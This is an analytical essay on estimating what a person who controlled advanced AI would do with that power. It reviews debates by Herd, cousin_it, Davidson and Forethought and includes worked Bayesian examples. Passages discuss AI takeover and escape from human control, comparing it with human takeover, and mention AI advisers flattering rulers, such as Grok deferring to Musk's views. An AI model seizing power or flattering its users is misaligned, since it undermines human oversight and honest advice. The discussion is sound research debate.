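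A second LessWrong essay, *China won't win the AI race* (2026), describes how its author had assumed that a Chinese victory would be much worse, then heard the political scientist Victor Shih discuss how the Chinese Communist Party might monitor AI. A party determined to keep power has a strong reason to stop an AI that might take it. A low opinion of the party's motives might therefore be a reason to trust it more to prevent machines from escaping human control.

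The author notes that China has turned down advanced Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let it buy, and has publicized court rulings that protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. These choices suggest that the government will accept slower AI progress for other goals, but those goals may be a domestic chip industry and social peace rather than safety. The author also acknowledges, citing Chernobyl, that officials in authoritarian states hide bad news from their superiors. A commenter added that the Communist Party might welcome powerful AI as a better way to enforce loyalty.

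Preventing an AI from escaping control is a different problem from deciding who should command an obedient one. One essayist, a citizen of an American ally, would still probably prefer the US to have obedient superintelligence but can see why much of the world would not. In a Gallup poll the essay cites, more people disapproved than approved of each country's leadership.

On the evidence in these debates, the US has a better chance than China of removing a controller who turns out badly, at least while its elections and courts still work. That advantage is substantial, but it comes from constraints on leaders and doesn't establish that American leaders have better values than Chinese ones.

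### How much weight a group deserves

It would also be a mistake to ignore group information, because evidence about individuals is so unreliable. Statisticians combine the two with a simple rule:

estimate = group average + weight × (individual evidence − group average)

weight = person-to-person variance / (person-to-person variance + noise variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Noise is the error in measuring one person.

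Suppose AI leaders' willingness to share power averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 10. An observer uses speeches and news reports to score one leader at 80, but such scores have a typical error of 20. The weight on the individual evidence is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2, so the best estimate is 50 + 0.2 × 30, or 56. A leader who scored 20 would get an estimate of 44. The rule moves estimates of admired and hated leaders toward the average by the same proportion.

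Better evidence gets more weight. If the observer averaged four independent scores, each with an error of 20, the noise variance would fall to 100, the weight would rise to 0.5 and the estimate would rise to 65. Scores from four journalists who had all interviewed the same former employee would not be independent.

Under this rule, an inaccurate stereotype can also badly distort an estimate. If the observer wrongly believed that AI leaders averaged 30, the estimate for the same leader would fall from 56 to 40, because four-fifths of any error about the group average carries over into the estimate. The choice of group therefore matters, and the observer should make it before looking at the individual evidence, to avoid being tempted to pick whichever group gives the desired answer.

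This formula assumes that errors are as likely to make someone look better as worse, which isn't true of a record that a publicist or a rival has assembled. It also keeps the average error small but makes unusual people look ordinary, which is a serious drawback when a few ruthless leaders could do most of the harm.

Nobody is punished on the basis of a forecast, so using group membership to make one isn't unfair in the way it would be in a criminal trial, though some people will object that it is. The most sensible use of the forecast is to decide what limits should apply to every controller, whatever their nationality or beliefs.

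### A full estimate for an invented leader

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a chief executive is sincere, meaning that she would give up a large advantage to spare others serious harm. The observer thinks that 30% of comparable leaders are sincere. The executive has signed a safety pledge, which sincere leaders are 1.125 times as likely to do as insincere ones, and has turned down a lucrative deal on safety grounds, which sincere leaders are 4 times as likely to do.

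A 30% probability means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by each likelihood ratio in turn gives:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of sincerity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| Signed the pledge | 1.125 | 0.48 | 33% |
| Turned down the deal | 4 | 1.93 | 66% |

The estimate depends heavily on the base rate in the first row. The same evidence would give 33% with a base rate of 10%, and 82% with a base rate of 50%. The estimate also depends on how the observer learned about the deal. If her press office announces only the sacrifices she makes, the ratio might be about 1.5 rather than 4, which would lower the estimate to 42%.

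Double counting can cause an even larger error. If a 30% base rate is already low because the comparable leaders are billionaires, an observer who treats her fortune as fresh evidence of selfishness, with odds of 2 to 1 against her, would wrongly cut the estimate from 66% to 49%. Observers can easily do this without noticing, by reading greed into an ordinary business decision because a billionaire made it.

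Suppose that eight former colleagues also say she can't be trusted, and that each account on its own would count 2 to 1 against her. If the accounts were independent, together they would count 256 to 1 against her and reduce the estimate to less than 1%. But if all eight people are describing the same two episodes, the evidence is only about 4 to 1 against her. That cancels the evidence from the deal she turned down and returns the estimate to 33%.

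Extra witnesses do add evidence if there was doubt about whether the episodes happened. For example, each episode might count 3 to 1 against her if it were certain, but only 2 to 1 on a single account because the witness might be mistaken. More witnesses could then raise the total for the two episodes from 4 to 1 toward 9 to 1, which would leave her at about 18%, but they couldn't raise it further without describing something new. The same discount applies to eight friends who praise her for the same two kind acts.

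## Predicting what a person would do with unprecedented power

Every executive, general and president whose conduct researchers have studied needed other people. They had to keep allies, pay workers, and satisfy voters or at least soldiers. OpenAI's executives, for example, dropped their "countries plan" after employees talked about quitting. Capable AI could remove these needs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a country will no longer need empowered and healthy citizens to compete. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that automation could make human labor less valuable and give small groups large AI workforces.

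Predicting what a controller would do with unprecedented power means extrapolating beyond anything anyone has observed, and extrapolation can miss abrupt changes. For example, someone who had only ever heated water from 20°C to 90°C would expect slightly hotter water at 110°C and wouldn't predict that it turns to steam.

Someone who controlled advanced AI might need other people less, and this could lead them to treat people better or worse. Needing others restrains leaders, but it also gives them reasons to hurt people, such as rivals who might overthrow them or workers they can exploit. Horowitz and Stam's work on autocrats suggests that the person's own inclinations would matter more, but it doesn't show whether those inclinations would be kind.

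### The case that secure power improves people

The AI alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in August 2026 that most people would behave better. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he calls most people "basically good", meaning that they wish others well more than harm. He thinks rulers have done terrible things mostly out of fear, greed, rivalry or ignorance. A king needed his subjects' labor, was flattered by his advisers, and might see his family tortured to death if he lost his throne. The sole controller of an obedient superintelligence would have no rival to fear, would not need anyone's labor, and could get accurate advice from it. Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies", so that a moderately kind person would become kinder over decades or centuries.

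He estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome under one such ruler, and a 1–10% chance that a truly horrible person, someone with extreme sadism or lack of empathy, would gain control. He thinks such people make up less than 1% of humanity but hold more than their share of powerful positions.

Together, these two ranges almost exclude a ruler who starts out decent and goes wrong, yet Herd lists several ways that could happen. For instance, a well-meaning ruler might never accept that some AI systems can suffer, might demand adulation, or might stop other people's moral views from developing.

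Herd says he has spent limited time on the question, has found almost no close analysis by anyone else, and considers his numerical guesses as unreliable as other people's intuitions. He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better. He argues only that a single ruler would be less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons, and that comparison depends on military technology as well as on values.

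The strongest part of his argument is that such a ruler could be generous while giving up little of what he has. Under logarithmic utility, a ruler who cared about everyone else combined only a thousandth as much as about himself would still give them about 0.1% of his resources. If AI had made the world economy a million times larger, that 0.1% would be a thousand times what the world produces today.

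But this works only for people the ruler wishes well, however slightly. Someone who loves humanity can still hate a former business partner. With a small share of his resources, a ruler who felt a little goodwill toward most people and a little ill will toward his critics could make most people rich and torment the critics.

### Nothing forces a ruler to grow

Herd developed his case in a debate with a LessWrong writer called cousin_it. They exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month, each revising his statement to answer the other's, and still disagreed. cousin_it expects unaccountable power to make rulers treat people worse, as it usually has. He argues that a ruler with plenty to spare might prefer new creatures of his own design to existing people, and that a well-meaning one might impose his religion or ideology on everyone. If several rulers competed, he thinks those who spent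 the least on ordinary people would probably win.

Herd finds it hard to believe that a ruler would settle forever for a dull, unimaginative future. Other commenters thought he was projecting his own values onto everyone else. One compared him to a Christian who can't imagine anyone going through life without ever trying to worship God.

The same commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent, because people often grow morally through hardship they didn't choose. A three-year-old who got whatever they asked for, and whose brain matured only on request, would probably not grow into a wise adult. An adult with unlimited power might not grow much either.

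Herd's optimism depends partly on how long a ruler has to reflect. If a ruler had a 1% chance each year of starting to reflect seriously, the chance that he would do so within 300 years would be about 95%. But the commenter pointed out that he might first make a request that prevented this, such as asking his AI to remove his doubts. If the chance of that were 4% a year, he would have only a 20% chance of reflecting first, however long he lived.

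Herd replied that his argument doesn't require anyone's values to change, since a person with ordinary goodwill and great power would already do a lot of good. This is easier to defend than his claim that power purifies, but it depends entirely on the values the person has at the start.

Another commenter pointed out that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might try to control opinion. Herd agreed that this worry would remain but considered it far milder than the fear of torture. He said the easiest way to win people's approval would be to give them what they want. He also thought a ruler who had his AI make everyone admire him would not necessarily do much harm, though many of the people affected would presumably disagree if they were still able to.

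One reader of *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* objected that a person who hurts others for a small gain is what we mean by an evil person, and that removing the gain would not make him good. Herd answered that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could outproduce everyone else. The reader seems right that removing the gain would not change the person's character. Herd may still be right that abundance would prevent crimes committed for money, but it would not remove the temptations of sex, status and revenge.

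### Testing the historical examples

cousin_it and Herd both discuss Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo committed atrocities. cousin_it uses him to argue that abuse depends on the difference in power. The comparison is clever because Leopold's personality was the same in both places. But Belgium's parliament could restrain him, and he was also making a fortune from Congolese rubber. The example therefore can't show whether the atrocities came from a lack of accountability or from greed. A controller of advanced AI might also be unaccountable, but Herd thinks such a person would have no reason to act on greed.

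cousin_it's next example is the early United States, which did not need Native Americans for anything and treated them terribly. Herd replies that settlers wanted their land. That may be little comfort, since superintelligence would not create more land on Earth, and a controller might want the places where other people live.

Herd's main example is Russian serfdom. He argues that nobles exploited serfs mostly for money, seldom out of sadism, and were often harshest when they faced financial ruin. He says that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models. Even on his account, nobles could have improved their serfs' lives at relatively little cost and generally didn't, which suggests that people like them may be generous only when it costs them almost nothing.

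He also blames much of the death toll under dictators on ignorance. A Soviet regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed. An honest AI adviser could have prevented that. But some dictators were ignorant because they punished people who told them the truth. When China's defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap Forward in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and the famine got worse.

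cousin_it argues from India that sharing power saves lives, because famines killed many millions under British rule and stopped after independence. India has indeed had no famine since then on the scale of Bengal's in 1943. Other things changed as well, including the end of a world war, but politicians who need votes do have a strong reason to prevent famine. A controller who didn't need votes would lack that reason, and the example can't tell us whether goodwill would replace it.

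People's power over animals may be the closest thing to secure power over others, because animals can't vote, strike or take revenge. Herd notes that most people are kind to their pets. But most people also accept the suffering of other animals in exchange for cheaper food. By 2025, factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). AI might make cheap food possible without the suffering, but people whom an AI's controller didn't favor would still have reason to worry.

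None of these cases involves a ruler who was secure and well informed and did not need his subjects. An observer can still look at how a leader behaves in situations that come close, such as dealing with a defeated rival or a dismissed employee who can't afford a lawyer. Good behavior toward people who can't retaliate is more likely to continue than good behavior toward investors.

### What seizing power reveals about a person

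Herd reasons mainly from what most people are like, while Davidson asks what kind of person would take over. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he argues that today's AI models are kinder and more honest than most people. But most people would never seize power, so learning that someone has done so is evidence about their character, and the same is true of an AI.

Davidson illustrates this with a graph, and invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that the quality of values follows a bell curve among both humans and AI systems, and that only those who score below −1 seize power. The average among those who do is:

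average = overall average − standard deviation × (height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff / share below the cutoff)

| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Share below −1 | 16% | 31% |
| Average among those who seize power | −1.53 | −2.92 |

The AI systems are better on average, but they vary so much more that the ones bad enough to seize power are much worse than the humans who would do the same.

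The same reasoning applies to two human leaders, with the standard deviation now representing an observer's uncertainty about each. Suppose the observer thinks equally well of a founder with a long public record and an official they know almost nothing about. If each seized power, the observer should lower their estimate of the official more.

Davidson then corrects his graph. He writes that whether people seize power depends more on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and respect the law than on their long-term goals. The cutoff should therefore apply to that trait, and the effect on goals depends on how closely the two are correlated. If the correlation were 0.3, humans who scored below −1 on respect for limits would average 0.3 × −1.53, or about −0.46, on the quality of their goals, which is worse than average but not extremely bad.

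Davidson seems to expect a closer relationship than that for humans. He thinks a person who seized power for a small group would probably be self-obsessed, and that humans are more likely than AI to act from sadism or revenge. Overall, he leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though several commenters replied that this holds only if training AI to have good values is easy. But he also makes a version of Herd's argument, that ruthless people often mistreat others as a means to an end and might behave better once they had nothing left to gain.

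Herd thinks good people might seize power too, if a trustworthy AI told them that everyone could die otherwise. The more often good people did this, the less we could infer about someone's values from the fact that they seized power. An ambitious person could also claim to have received the same warning.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* doubted that we can learn much from past conquerors, even about which people would let humanity survive. Those conquerors all needed some people's cooperation, so they may have been kind to their own side for practical reasons. Another commenter answered that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other people, so a ruler would want humans around. The first commenter thought AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans, and might satisfy a ruler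 just as well. A ruler who did want human company could also get it through fear.

### Seizing power, receiving it and drifting into it

Davidson's argument applies to people who take power deliberately. *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces the 80,000 Hours article, treats deliberate power seizure as only one of several ways power could become concentrated. In an interview with Qureshi, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar emphasized more gradual changes. For example, a rich person can spend money on AI workers and use them to make more money, without planning a coup.

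How someone got power should therefore affect the estimate. Suppose that 10% of potential controllers are ruthless, meaning that they would harm many people to gain or keep control. The likelihood ratios below are guesses about how much more often ruthless people would arrive by each route:

| How the person got power | Likelihood ratio | Chance that they are ruthless |
|---|---|---|
| Seized it illegally | 20 | 69% |
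| Received it lawfully from others | 2 | 18% |
| Drifted into it | 1.2 | 12% |

A legislature might give a president emergency control over AI, or a board might put a trusted chief executive in charge of a merged national project. Ruthless people would campaign harder for these jobs, but the people filling them could also look for restraint. A chief executive might also gain power without seeking it, by selling a popular product that most of the economy came to depend on.

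People who drift into power must eventually notice that they have it, and we may learn more about their values from what they do then than from how they got it. Suppose someone asks the chief executive in the last row to accept an outside body with the right to overrule them. If 90% of ruthless leaders would refuse and 40% of other leaders would, a refusal raises the chance that this chief executive is ruthless from 12% to 23%.

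A person can also gain power by more than one route. A president who lawfully received emergency powers and then refused to give them up when they expired would have seized power, so the observer should switch to the first row.

### How much today's values matter after decades of reflection

Herd expects a ruler's long-term decisions to depend less on the values they start with than on decades or centuries of thinking. If so, estimating their present values might seem pointless.

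Suppose that leaders' scores for concern for other people have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each score then changes at random by about 2 points a year. The correlation between today's scores and later ones would be 0.58 after 50 years and 0.33 after 200. Today's values would therefore help predict how someone would rule over the coming decades, which is as far ahead as most people now alive would care about for themselves.

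Present values also determine whether the reflection happens, because a new ruler would soon have to decide whether critics may speak, whether to make any decisions permanent, and what sort of AI adviser to have. Herd thinks a superintelligent adviser would flatter a ruler only if asked to, and that the ruler would remember asking. But he concedes in a footnote that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that the same tendency would lead rulers to tell their AI to flatter them.

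cousin_it expects rulers to insist on a "yes-man AI" and cites the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits. That dispute is weak evidence for his claim, because someone can want an obedient tool and still want honest advice from it. Grok's habit of looking up Musk's opinions is a better warning.

Even an honest AI adviser would influence which values the ruler ended up with. One of Herd's critics noted that an AI that favored consistency might point out contradictions in what the ruler said, while another might recommend Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology it had invented, and might truthfully say that the ruler would be happier adopting one of them. A forecast of the ruler's reflective values therefore depends partly on predictions about the AI and whoever trained it.

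It is also unclear how quickly anyone could reflect. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that something like a long period of moral reflection need not take long once AI can do enormous amounts of thinking. Stefan Torges of Forethought writes in the subtitle of a November 2026 essay that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." A ruler could read a perfect summary of a thousand years of moral argument in an afternoon without changing as a person.

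### Whether people would converge

It would matter much less who was in control if everyone who thought long enough reached the same good conclusions. *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that this probably wouldn't happen. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed some version of it, in which even a global dictator would work out what was best and do it.

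People today agree on a lot, but much of that agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Once AI had supplied those, people would have to decide what to use them for. Someone who wanted to maximize pleasure and someone who wanted to fulfill people's wishes would both cure malaria, but they might then build very different worlds. People also conform to avoid being shunned, and someone who controlled advanced AI would have less reason to worry about that.

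Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 meters in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People may agree now only because they have done so little moral reflection.

Herd predicts that most people would eventually adopt "roughly libertarian utilitarianism", meaning freedom and well-being for everyone, with a large share of resources set aside for the ruler's own projects. One commenter found this much too specific. Moorhouse and MacAskill would add that even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which minds can have them.

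If there are objective moral truths, they might strike most people as alien, so a ruler could learn them and not care. If there are none, little would lead people who start with different values to converge. In either case, a ruler may not want to act on the results of open-ended reflection. Politicians already pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken.

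Wealth may also do less to make people generous than Herd hopes. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. A person's selfish wishes can also keep growing. Some people might want ever more galaxies as collector's items or shrines to themselves. The 6% figure counts only philanthropy and covers people who still compete with one another, but it gives little support to the idea that wealth alone makes people generous.

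These arguments do not refute Herd, because he and Forethought use different standards. He asks whether most people would consider life under a ruler good. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the future would achieve most of the value it could, and MacAskill estimates that it will achieve 5–10%. A ruler could meet Herd's standard by making everyone now alive healthy, rich and free, and still fall far short of Moorhouse and MacAskill's by filling distant galaxies with monuments.

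Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise. A minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could bargain with a majority that didn't, provided that protecting those minds required little sacrifice from the majority. Someone could ruin such bargains by threatening to make things worse unless they got concessions. Concentrated power also makes good bargains less likely, because a small group of rulers may not include anyone who shares the minority's concern.

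Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) tries to estimate how many people should share power. Its simple models favor roughly 10,000 to a million, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen humans do. A smaller group might include nobody who would devote most of their resources to the right goals, while a much larger one might include someone who would destroy everything. The estimate is very rough, because the essay puts the share of people who would devote most of their resources to the right goals anywhere from one in four to one in a million. The chance that seven randomly chosen rulers would include at least one such person is 87% if the share is one in four, but less than one in 100,000 if it is one in a million.

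A lone ruler might hear only from people who depend on him. The essay suggests that most of the improvement in reflection would come from replacing one ruler with tens or hundreds who could argue as equals. Herd also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person. But a group that seized power together would probably come from the same laboratory or administration, and its members might agree about nearly everything.
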